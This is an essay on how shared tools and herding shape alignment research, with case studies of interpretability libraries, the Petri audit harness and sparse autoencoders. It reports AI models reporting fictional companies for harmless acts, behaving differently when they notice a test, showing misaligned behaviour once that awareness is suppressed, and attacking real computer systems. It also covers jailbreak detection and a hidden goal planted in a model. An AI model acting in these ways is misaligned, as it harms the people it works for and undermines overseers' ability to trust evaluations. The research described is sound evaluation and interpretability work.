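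Researchers also have to be able to recognise a success. Romero (2017) points out that the defence of the priority rule assumes that findings replicate, although the rule discourages replication by giving little credit to whoever comes second. This is a serious problem for alignment, where a method can score well without making a model safe. If A's users can collect credit for successes that aren't real, A's credit rises above its true chance of working, just as it does when a tool doubles the credit. Equal shares are another idealisation, and *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) argues that the way news spreads through a scientific community can make the priority rule work against some of its members.

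Finally, the example keeps the number of researchers at forty, a simplification that Kitcher calls unreasonable in his own model. A convenient tool may bring new people into the field. If twenty newcomers join the thirty people on A while ten stay on B, B's share drops from a quarter to a sixth, but the chance that something works rises from 65.2% to 67.3%. This counts as convergence even though nobody has left either approach. In such a case, the number of people still working on the alternative is more informative than their percentage.

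### When sharing results ends disagreement too soon

Researchers can also converge because they see one another's results. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each studies the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one.

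The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each test has a 40% chance of going this way if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After all four researchers have seen both results, even the most hopeful one puts the probability that the new treatment is better at only 0.46, so everyone returns to the old treatment. Further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. The chance that both tests mislead them in this way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most hopeful researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and they would have run another test.

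Zollman then simulated larger groups. Researchers who saw only their two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took longer. In a later version of the model, stubborn initial beliefs also protected groups from being misled by unlucky early results. But when stubborn researchers also had limited information, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds, which was too long for their disagreement to be useful.

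Zollman's result depends heavily on the difficulty of the problem. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, a difference that takes a great deal of data to detect. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of limited sharing fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

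Larger groups also gained less from limited sharing. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs and limited sharing in 100%, but limited sharing took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for full sharing. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting of this model in which full sharing was more accurate, so Zollman may well be right about the direction of the effect. Over most of the range, though, limiting sharing only slowed the researchers down.

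The effect occurs only in small groups that collect little data at a time and compare options of nearly equal quality. Parts of alignment research may fit that description. Some of its questions have only a few groups working on them, and some tests, such as full runs of the AuditBench agent, are expensive to repeat. Even there, Rosenstock and colleagues think hiding results is the wrong remedy. They would rather have some researchers keep investigating both options and require more data before treating a question as settled.

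Researchers willing to explore may be hard to find. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, since each explorer has to work on an option that looks worse while the whole group benefits from what they learn. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that prolong diversity can also stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

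Both sets of simulations leave out the danger of a flaw in a shared tool. The simulated researchers get misleading results from bad luck in separate trials, which more data corrects, but more data collected with a flawed instrument does not correct the instrument's error. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. He had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori*, now known as the main cause of peptic ulcers, very poorly. Philosophers often blame the long neglect of the bacterial theory on the wide influence of his study. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) disputes this using a digital analysis of texts, and argues that the case does not illustrate harm from sharing information too freely.

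Palmer would probably have made the same mistake again if he had examined another thousand biopsies with the same stain. Similarly, if forty groups use an evaluation harness with a scoring flaw, they will all tend to make the same mistake, and they are unlikely to find it until somebody tests the models another way.

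## How shared software changes which questions get asked

A shared tool can narrow a field even if it has no flaws and changes nobody's mind. A library makes some experiments easier to run but not others, so researchers who choose sensibly run more of the easier ones.

Suppose a researcher thinks learning how training produced a harmful behavior is twice as valuable as learning which parts of a network carry out a simple task. Either project takes six weeks, so she studies training. Then somebody releases a library that cuts projects on simple tasks to one week. She can now finish six of them in the time one training project takes, and together they are worth three times as much to her. She switches, even though she still thinks the question about training matters twice as much as any one of the others.

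The researcher is right to switch for a while. If each week-long project on simple tasks teaches her half as much as the one before, the third teaches her only a quarter as much as the first. That is less than she would learn from a week of work on training, so she should go back to training after two. But if employers count papers, she may never go back, because she can produce six papers on simple tasks for every one on training.

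In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) gave a name to cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the algorithms decades before the field took them seriously, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplications that the networks need. In the 2000s, some researchers tried graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games and film. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

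Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome, so most people who wanted one had to work in lower-level languages. Hooker argues that rule-based AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these languages easily.

### The interpretability libraries

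Researchers who study the internals of language models now have a set of free tools that work together. The oldest is TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda wrote after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found very little open-source software for this work. It can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 architecture families. With a few lines of code, a researcher can record, edit, remove or replace any activation while the model runs, which covers the central step of circuit discovery.

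TransformerLens offers the same commands for many models because it maps each one onto standard parts, such as attention and normalisation. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes the uniform places where users can attach code. Models built from other parts need more work. Mamba models, for instance, process text without the attention mechanism that defines a transformer. TransformerLens can record their activations, but this support is experimental, and the library's standard verification suite does not cover them because it is designed for transformers. The maintainers may extend the suite if such models become a priority or a user asks. The library does include a function that computes a matrix from a Mamba-2 model for comparison with a transformer's attention patterns, which makes it easy to study the model by asking a question drawn from work on transformers.

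The most expensive part is a set of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models and released for free. They cover up to three sites in each layer: the attention output, the output of the layer's other main component (the MLP), and the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to.

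| Model | Layers with SAEs | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | all 26 | attention, MLP, residual stream |
| Gemma 2 9B | all 42 | attention, MLP, residual stream |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3 of 46 | residual stream |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 3 of 42 | residual stream |

Anyone can follow a concept through every layer of the 9B model, but doing the same in the 27B model would require training at least 135 more SAEs. Languages other than English are also harder to study. Of the types of text that Lieberum and colleagues tested, the SAEs did worst on a multilingual collection, probably because they were trained mostly on English text.

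A small group can train a single SAE. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, training a fairly large one takes about a day on eight of Google's older TPU chips. If the group stores the 9B model's activations, it also needs about 100 tebibytes of disk space. The full suite took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of storage.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, estimates that reproducing the suite would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in training compute. He takes a fifth of GPT-3's computation, converts it into about 175,000 hours on a modern chip running at half its peak speed, and prices each hour at $1.20 to $2.00. The real cost would probably be higher. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and of storing them, and Potts says his assumed speed may be too high because he believes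 the suite used a slower, more precise number format.

Lieberum and colleagues point out that SAEs, unlike probes, can be very expensive and difficult to train. But now that a suite of them is free, anyone working on Gemma 2 can download an SAE in minutes, while a probe still requires labelled examples. This makes SAEs the more convenient method, without any new evidence about which works better. Because the suite covers only Gemma 2, it also gives people a reason to study that model instead of another.

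Lieberum and colleagues listed 25 open problems that the suite might help with, 13 of them under headings about understanding, criticising or improving SAEs. Some of the others are older questions about models, such as how fine-tuning changes their internals. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) studies that question using Gemma Scope 2, a later release that covers the Gemma 3 models.

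Two further tools make these SAEs easier to use. Decode Research's *SAELens* is a library for training and loading them, and its opening example loads the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of the 2B model. The library works with any model written in PyTorch, the usual framework, but researchers whose SAEs come from another library may have to write a custom loader. Neuronpedia is a website where people can search more than 50 million SAE features and other directions, see which texts activate them, and use them to steer a model, all without writing code. In October 2026 its front page listed 40 models, including 18 versions of Gemma and 12 of Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers using the website therefore have only a few dozen models to choose from, compared with thousands if they work in code.

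Adding an unusual model to the site takes extra work. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe adding an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Negative activations carried meaning in this model, so they made a new display for both positive and negative activations. The site's existing software for labelling features returned unhelpful descriptions such as "snippets of code", so they wrote a new labeller. They also simplified a Python dataset because existing ones contained words that were not in the model's training data.

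Building custom interpretability tools is getting cheaper. Lin and colleagues write that, with the best AI models, it often takes a few dollars and a good prompt. If so, the need to write custom code should no longer deter many people from asking an unusual question, although the computation behind something like Gemma Scope would still be expensive. AI agents may also pick up the field's defaults. For example, Nous Research's *SAELens*, a set of instructions for the company's agent, introduces SAELens as the primary library for work on sparse autoencoders.

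### Turning a failure into a test

Evaluation harnesses also change how much work it takes to test a model's behaviour. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, runs inside Inspect. To test a hypothesis about a model by hand, a researcher designs scenarios, builds a simulated workplace with its tools and emails, runs the model, reads the transcripts and adds up the results. Petri automates every step after the scenario design, which reduces the hands-on work to minutes. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

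Suppose a researcher worries that a model will encourage a user who is having a manic episode. The researcher writes a seed, a short set of instructions in ordinary language. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, has more than 170 ready-made seeds, including one for this case. An auditor model then invents the user, writes the target model's system prompt and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target doesn't encourage the user, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.

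A judge model reads all the branches of the conversation and scores them from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, such as sycophancy. It cites particular messages to justify its scores. Researchers can also write their own dimensions, and one example in Petri's *Customize judge* is just "Rate attempts to disable or bypass oversight". In Inspect's terms, the seed is an item in the dataset, the auditor is the solver and the judge is the scorer.

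A failure fits this format only if it shows up in a transcript and a judge model can recognise it there. A model that withholds an answer it knows may leave nothing for the judge to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner likewise separate failures that already have public benchmarks from hard-to-supervise tasks such as eliciting latent knowledge. A very long audit could in principle cover a model that slowly skews a company's research over a year, but the auditor would have to simulate the year and the judge would have to notice the skew. A theorist who asks what honesty would mean for a system far more intelligent than people has no target model to test.

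The target may also realise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this with more realistic seeds and a filter on the auditor's messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested, by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. But several models also took less unprompted initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models were missing the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. A short audit works best when the temptation is easy to spot, but that also makes the target most likely to suspect a test.

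Petri also cannot measure how often a model will deceive people in ordinary use. Anthropic cautions that absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could trigger a behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". The scores are more useful for comparing models on the same seeds, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to keep the judge's rubric fixed when making such comparisons. A group that thinks of a better definition of deception must then rescore all its earlier models, which is a reason to keep the old definition.

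Researchers can write their own seeds, rubrics and auditor tools for Petri, so they aren't limited to the built-in ones. Anthropic advises them to drop an idea if it is unclear what the test would measure. This is good advice for writing a test, since nobody can interpret the score from a vague seed. But some worries about alignment are still vague because nobody has worked them out yet, and a group that explores only through Petri would tend to drop those too.

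### What researchers gain by sharing

Hand-built tests restrict researchers as well. Anthropic argues that people who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Petri grew from 111 seeds to 181 in three months, including new ones on collusion between AI agents and on conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic's researchers write that they spend most of their seed-writing time thinking up behaviours and scenarios, which is how defenders of shared tools hope people will use the time they save.

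Tests that take little effort also let researchers follow up on surprises. While running its first seeds, Anthropic saw models try to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies they worked for. It then varied the scenario one factor at a time. Models reported more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act, and less often when the company's leaders were not involved. Some tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy. A team building each version by hand might have stopped at the first observation.

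Shared code also makes results easier to check. Someone who distrusts a Petri score can read the messages the judge model cited, or have a different judge score the same transcript without repeating the audit. Petri's developers recommend checking a sample by hand, because a judge model may not apply a rubric as its author intended.

Shared software helps small groups and newcomers most. Nanda writes that people can solve many important problems in interpretability with a small model in an online notebook. Lin and colleagues describe how Zach Goldfine, while still learning the field, built a harness for replicating interpretability papers. He used it for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, across six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Low costs may draw people like him toward small models, but he might not have done the replication at all if costs had been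 higher.

### Cause and popularity

Much of the evidence shows only that popular tools and popular methods go together, which would also happen if developers built tools for methods people already wanted. Lieberum and colleagues mentioned "recent excitement" about SAEs when they announced their suite, so the suite cannot have started it. Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations of what parts of a network respond to, and its makers turned it into a research platform in 2024 to serve more researchers. Its front page now prominently features newer methods that don't use SAEs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) notes that Kuhn thought the dominant paradigm shapes the development of new tools.

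Graphics chips are better evidence of causation because they came from outside the field. Manufacturers developed them for games, not because of enthusiasm for neural networks, and researchers took up deep networks after the chips made them affordable to train. But image datasets also grew during those years, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

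Her more recent example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised chips, so researchers have to pay more to study them at scale. Nobody knows whether the field lost anything, since capsule networks might have disappointed anyway. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the lottery as having both benefits and drawbacks, because concentrating on what current hardware runs well can speed up progress but also delay ideas that don't suit that hardware.

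In alignment research, Nanda says poor tools frustrated him when he tried to work independently, and Lieberum and colleagues name the price of training SAEs as a limit on research outside industry. These accounts support the first step of the mechanism, that poor tools and high prices hold people back, but they don't show what people would have studied otherwise. In the case of the fine-tuning paper, other researchers had studied the question before Gemma Scope existed, so the free SAEs may have influenced the choice of model and method without influencing the choice of question.

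Defaults might provide a cleaner test. The opening example in SAELens uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. That layer is near the middle of the network, but there is no other obvious reason to choose it. SAEs are also freely available for the same sites in layers 11 and 13. If published studies used layer 12 far more often than those two layers, the most likely explanation would be that researchers had copied the example. A fair count would exclude studies of how an SAE's size affects what it learns, because layer 12 is the only layer of that model with SAEs in the full range of sizes.

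## Sparse autoencoders: convergence and retreat from 2023 to 2026

Free downloads help explain why researchers who wanted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) used the same few, but the demand came first, from excitement about a theory of how neural networks store concepts and a few striking demonstrations. Over the next two years or so, interpretability researchers built SAEs, tested them and largely moved on. Several wrote down their reasons at the time, which makes SAEs the best-documented case of alignment researchers converging on a method.

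### What an SAE optimises

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron in a network would respond to one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and these directions overlap. Only a few concepts apply to any one word or image, so the overlaps cause little confusion.

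An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder takes the activations x, a list of numbers, and computes a much longer list z:

z = f(Ex + b)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from z:

x̂ = Dz + c

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of D is the direction for one dictionary item, and the corresponding entry of z gives that item's strength. A typical SAE for Gemma 2 2B turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 entries, of which perhaps 160 are nonzero.

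The standard training procedure minimises this sum, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active items to encourage sparsity, and λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer active items. Researchers usually report the error as explained variance, which is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing their average. They report sparsity as the average number of active items. For much of 2024, researchers considered an SAE better if it had less error at the same sparsity.

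An SAE can do well on both reconstruction error and sparsity without finding the model's own concepts. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, with one direction each for red, blue, square and circle. A dictionary with these four items needs two of them to reconstruct the activations for a red square. A dictionary of "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" needs only one. This second dictionary is the same size, at least as accurate and sparser, but anyone who trusted it would conclude that the network has no general concept of red.

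Anton Korznikov and colleagues measured how misleading the two quantities can be in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Nobody knows the true concepts in a real model, so they built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation mixed about 20 directions, and some directions appeared far more often than others, as they seem to in real models. They then trained four leading SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active items.

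All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK found 43% of the true directions while the other three found only 7–9%, almost all among the most common. Explained variance therefore could not distinguish the best design from the others. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while another design found 3 of the 3,200. So an SAE can succeed if its design suits the data. The test may also be harder than finding directions in a real model, because random directions interfere with each other more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands that a real model has.

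Reconstruction error also looks smaller than it is. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model working from an SAE's reconstruction instead of its own activations usually predicts as poorly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought that few people outside interpretability realised this, perhaps because papers reported the damage on a linear scale, even though the last small gains in prediction take the most compute. Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs for GPT-4, basically agreed. Neel Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAE quality, though he guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

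### How SAEs became the default

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) predate 2023. Andrew Ng described one in course notes in 2011, and another group applied one to word vectors in 2017. According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the wave of interest began when two teams, Hoagy Cunningham's and one at Anthropic, tried SAEs on language models.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a small one-layer model. A human rater scored how understandable the model's neurons were on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on such small models had features for recognisable things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Interpretability researchers already regarded unreadable neurons as an acute problem, so these features were the kind of early,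 incomplete success that Kuhn thought could attract people to a new approach.

In May 2024 Anthropic reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and briefly released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude. Its researchers found dictionary items related to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, and the model began mentioning the bridge in everything it wrote. Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who estimated the cost of Gemma Scope, thinks this was when the whole field committed fully to SAEs. He points out that Anthropic didn't compare the result with the obvious alternative of prompting the model to keep mentioning the bridge.

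On August 5, 2024, Potts wrote that the rapid convergence on SAEs "seems premature to me", because no record of empirical successes justified favouring them to the exclusion of other methods. He recalls meeting junior researchers around that time who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability. Potts had a stake, since he works on a rival family of methods, which test what a network computes by swapping activations between examples. But agarriga, who defends SAEs, also remembers a craze, and attributes much of it to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people he was mentoring. Neither of them counted researchers, but their recollections of the enthusiasm agree even though they disagree about the merits of SAEs.

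### Tests against simpler methods

The most influential test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already enable some easier task that wasn't possible before. They looked for a task that other people cared about and might suit SAEs, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

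The team expected SAE-based detectors to do better than ordinary probes on prompts unlike the ones in training. An ordinary probe can use every activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. An SAE-based detector that uses only a few readable concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to pick up such patterns.

They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying, and the test set used jailbreaks absent from training. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as training prompts that quoted a harmful request and asked how many words it contained, and test prompts that asked the model to repeat a request in capitals.

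The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single SAE item could not properly separate even the training prompts. With about 20 items, it was nearly perfect on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

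The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by 0.001 on the training prompts and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, apparently because the SAE had discarded some of the information that helps a probe generalize.

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. The probe's score of 0.999 left no room for noticeable improvement, so an SAE could at best have tied it. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. An SAE also helped the team improve the probe's training data. While preparing the data, they noticed that an SAE item for question marks was very good at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, because only the harmless ones included questions. They removed differences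 like this before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a prompt was harmless.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a much wider range of datasets in 2025. SAE-based probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and did so mainly when many of the labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples. They did better on simple concepts that matched a single dictionary item. The researchers also used SAEs to find faults in datasets, including a well-known grammar test with so many wrong labels that one SAE item was about as accurate as the labels. But they could find accidental patterns without an SAE, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe responded to most strongly. Most comparisons favoured the ordinary probe, though Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

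*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that Potts helped create, covers steering, the use of SAEs that Golden Gate Claude had made famous. SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Potts adds that on the basic version of the task, no method that edits a model's activations outperformed a good prompt.

Sixteen months later, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) overturned part of AxBench's result. Steering a model with an SAE requires knowing which dictionary item stands for which concept, and Neuronpedia publishes labels for this purpose. When researchers chose labels by a different method, SAEs steered far better than AxBench had reported, and about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that AxBench had used as a baseline. A fault in the shared labels had therefore made the SAEs look worse than they were. The new result doesn't show that SAEs steer better than a prompt.

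Researchers have also checked whether interpretability tools report findings when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that SAEs can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They argue that probes and even methods that intervene on a network can do the same, so this weakness gives no reason to prefer those methods to SAEs. According to agarriga, the results on random networks mostly show that the automatic labelling of dictionary items is still bad.

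Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, following an earlier paper, and later repeated the experiments on another layer and another model. In one version, they kept every direction in the dictionary close to its random starting point throughout training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could describe their items, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a given concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing a single fact without disturbing others.

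Directions kept "close" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, however, which is enough to learn something. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The score for picking out concepts hardly changed, probably because some of the 73,728 items will match almost any concept by chance. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence against the concept score and weaker evidence against the others. They describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

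### The retreat

When Smith and colleagues published their results, they also announced that the team would pause basic research on SAEs. They wrote that they changed course because of how many groups, including AxBench's, had found something similar and how few convincing successes there were. Their own experiment would not have been enough. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find realistic tasks on which SAEs beat a baseline. They thought a large investment had made most sense while people could hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. With that hope fading, they guessed that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs.

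Lee Sharkey's group also gave up on SAEs, because it doubted the theory of concepts behind them, and began breaking down a network's weights instead of its activations. According to Potts, Anthropic left SAEs in the same month as DeepMind and turned to transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict the output of one part of a network from its input, whereas an SAE rebuilds a single set of activations. Both methods rest on the hope that a sparse copy of a network can explain the original, so moving from one to the other diversified the research less than the new name suggests. Smith and colleagues did not expect either method to bring a major advance soon.

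In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six others from the DeepMind team were blunter about the past in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought they had made "significant tactical errors". They had wanted to find out whether SAEs could make any given activation readable, which would have simplified most of their other research. But they felt they had learned little about this in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had been comparing SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and could not tell what an improvement meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

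Researchers learned much more once they tried tasks with an outside measure of success. A later example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, but it had also become better at noticing that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Directions taken from SAEs were no better at suppressing the awareness than directions found by simpler means, even though people had worked on SAEs for years partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

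Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities more gradually. In December 2026, Lindsey describes the team's original programme as fully understanding networks by breaking them into readable components and working out how the components interact. SAEs and related methods were its main tools. Over the past year, the team has moved toward work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of the reasons are new demands, such as investigating why Claude models attacked real computer systems, so the change is not entirely a judgement on SAEs. However, Lindsey also writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

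*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one of the team's newer tools, a pair of language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which, as with SAEs, does not guarantee a true description. But this time the researchers compared the tool with baselines from the start. AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with it than with the alternatives. The researchers also checked individual findings about Claude Opus 4.6 by independent methods.

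### A convergence without evidence, or a bet that was worth making

Potts thinks the field acted irrationally both in converging on SAEs and in retreating from them. When it converged, SAEs had no record of success on practical tasks, and the mathematical case for them was weak because many different dictionaries can fit the same activations. In his view, people who took the evidence seriously would have spread their effort over several methods. He also says that negative results had little influence until influential people inside the SAE movement began to agree with them, and that opinion then turned against SAEs much more than the results warranted.

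When DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticized the whole attempt to reverse-engineer networks. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and he considered the outcome entirely foreseeable. He blamed the community's habits of thought, including what he called its "genius worship" of Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whose team led much of the early work. Because his criticism extended beyond SAEs, evidence about them supports only part of his case.

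The record partly supports the claim about insiders. Gao and Nanda accepted much of Bushnaq's criticism in 2024, yet DeepMind spent much of that year on SAEs. However, AxBench came from outside the movement and was one of the results that changed the DeepMind team's mind. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the Kantamneni paper, so some insiders were producing negative results. The main negative results appeared within a few months of one another, so opinion would have shifted suddenly in early 2025 whether people were following the evidence or DeepMind.

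On a more favourable reading, SAEs were a bet that could justify a lot of effort even at poor odds, because success would have let researchers read almost any activation and find concepts nobody had thought to look for. DeepMind's team made a testable prediction, found it was wrong and moved most of its effort elsewhere less than two years after the 2023 papers. Kuhn thought normal science should work this way, with commitment to a method leading researchers to expectations precise enough to be wrong.

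SAEs have also helped researchers discover that models represent whether they know about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead internally. In one exercise, researchers used SAEs to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are powerful for finding things nobody expected, but that building a dataset and training a probe is better for studying something already identified. Comparing the two methods also showed that probes worked better than the team had expected, which may matter more for monitoring models than anything SAEs did.

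But researchers took longer than they should have to find out whether SAEs worked as well as hoped. They could probably have compared SAEs with ordinary probes a year earlier, since probes were already established and easy to train, and the comparison needs only an open model and some labelled prompts. Instead, they worked on improving reconstruction error because it was the number everyone reported. A large potential benefit might justify putting many people on SAEs, but the easiest informative test should still have come before 2025.

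The field converged on SAEs more than the evidence justified. The favourable reading relies mostly on what SAEs might have achieved, which is a reason for some people to pursue the method but not for a field to treat it as the only one. It is much less clear that the convergence was hard to reverse. Probes and prompting were still available, Potts and others had kept working on causal methods, and DeepMind's researchers took up new topics within months. On this evidence, the episode looks more like a fad that used a lot of resources and had useful by-products than like premature narrowing. The worst losses would be hard to see, though, because research that nobody pursued has no results to count.

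### Whether the retreat went too far

By the time agarriga wrote about the end of the SAE bubble, people were saying that SAEs simply don't work and that researchers should do something else. agarriga considers this an overcorrection, but admits that SAEs had not helped in agarriga's own research. Many dictionary items are unreadable, but a good portion are readable, and researchers can account for reconstruction error. When tracing how a model produces an answer, they can add a component containing everything the SAE missed. If that component matters for the answer, they know not to trust the SAE there. Anthropic traced a large number of circuits with this technique.

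The later steering results give the complaint some support, since people who had written off SAEs because of AxBench were relying partly on bad labels. Teams can also be misled into dropping a method because a respected team dropped it, just as they can be misled into adopting one. Work on SAEs continues, however. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes SAEs as a valuable tool and includes work by Anthropic's research fellows on a new variety that averages over each turn of a conversation. The field seems to have cut its investment in SAEs without abandoning them, which is roughly what DeepMind's team had recommended.

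Nick Cammarata, who helped Olah develop the original evidence for superposition, now thinks the mistake came before SAEs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the two of them misread that evidence. They had found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread the concept of a car across unrelated dog neurons, and took this as a sign that the network was storing the concept there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says no later layer retrieves it. They never showed another such circuit, and Cammarata knows of none.

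If most neurons are readable, researchers could have studied them directly instead of training a second network to untangle them. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the units examined have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because models and tools have improved and the newer estimate depends on what counts as one function. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and one company's audit can't establish that most neurons are readable.

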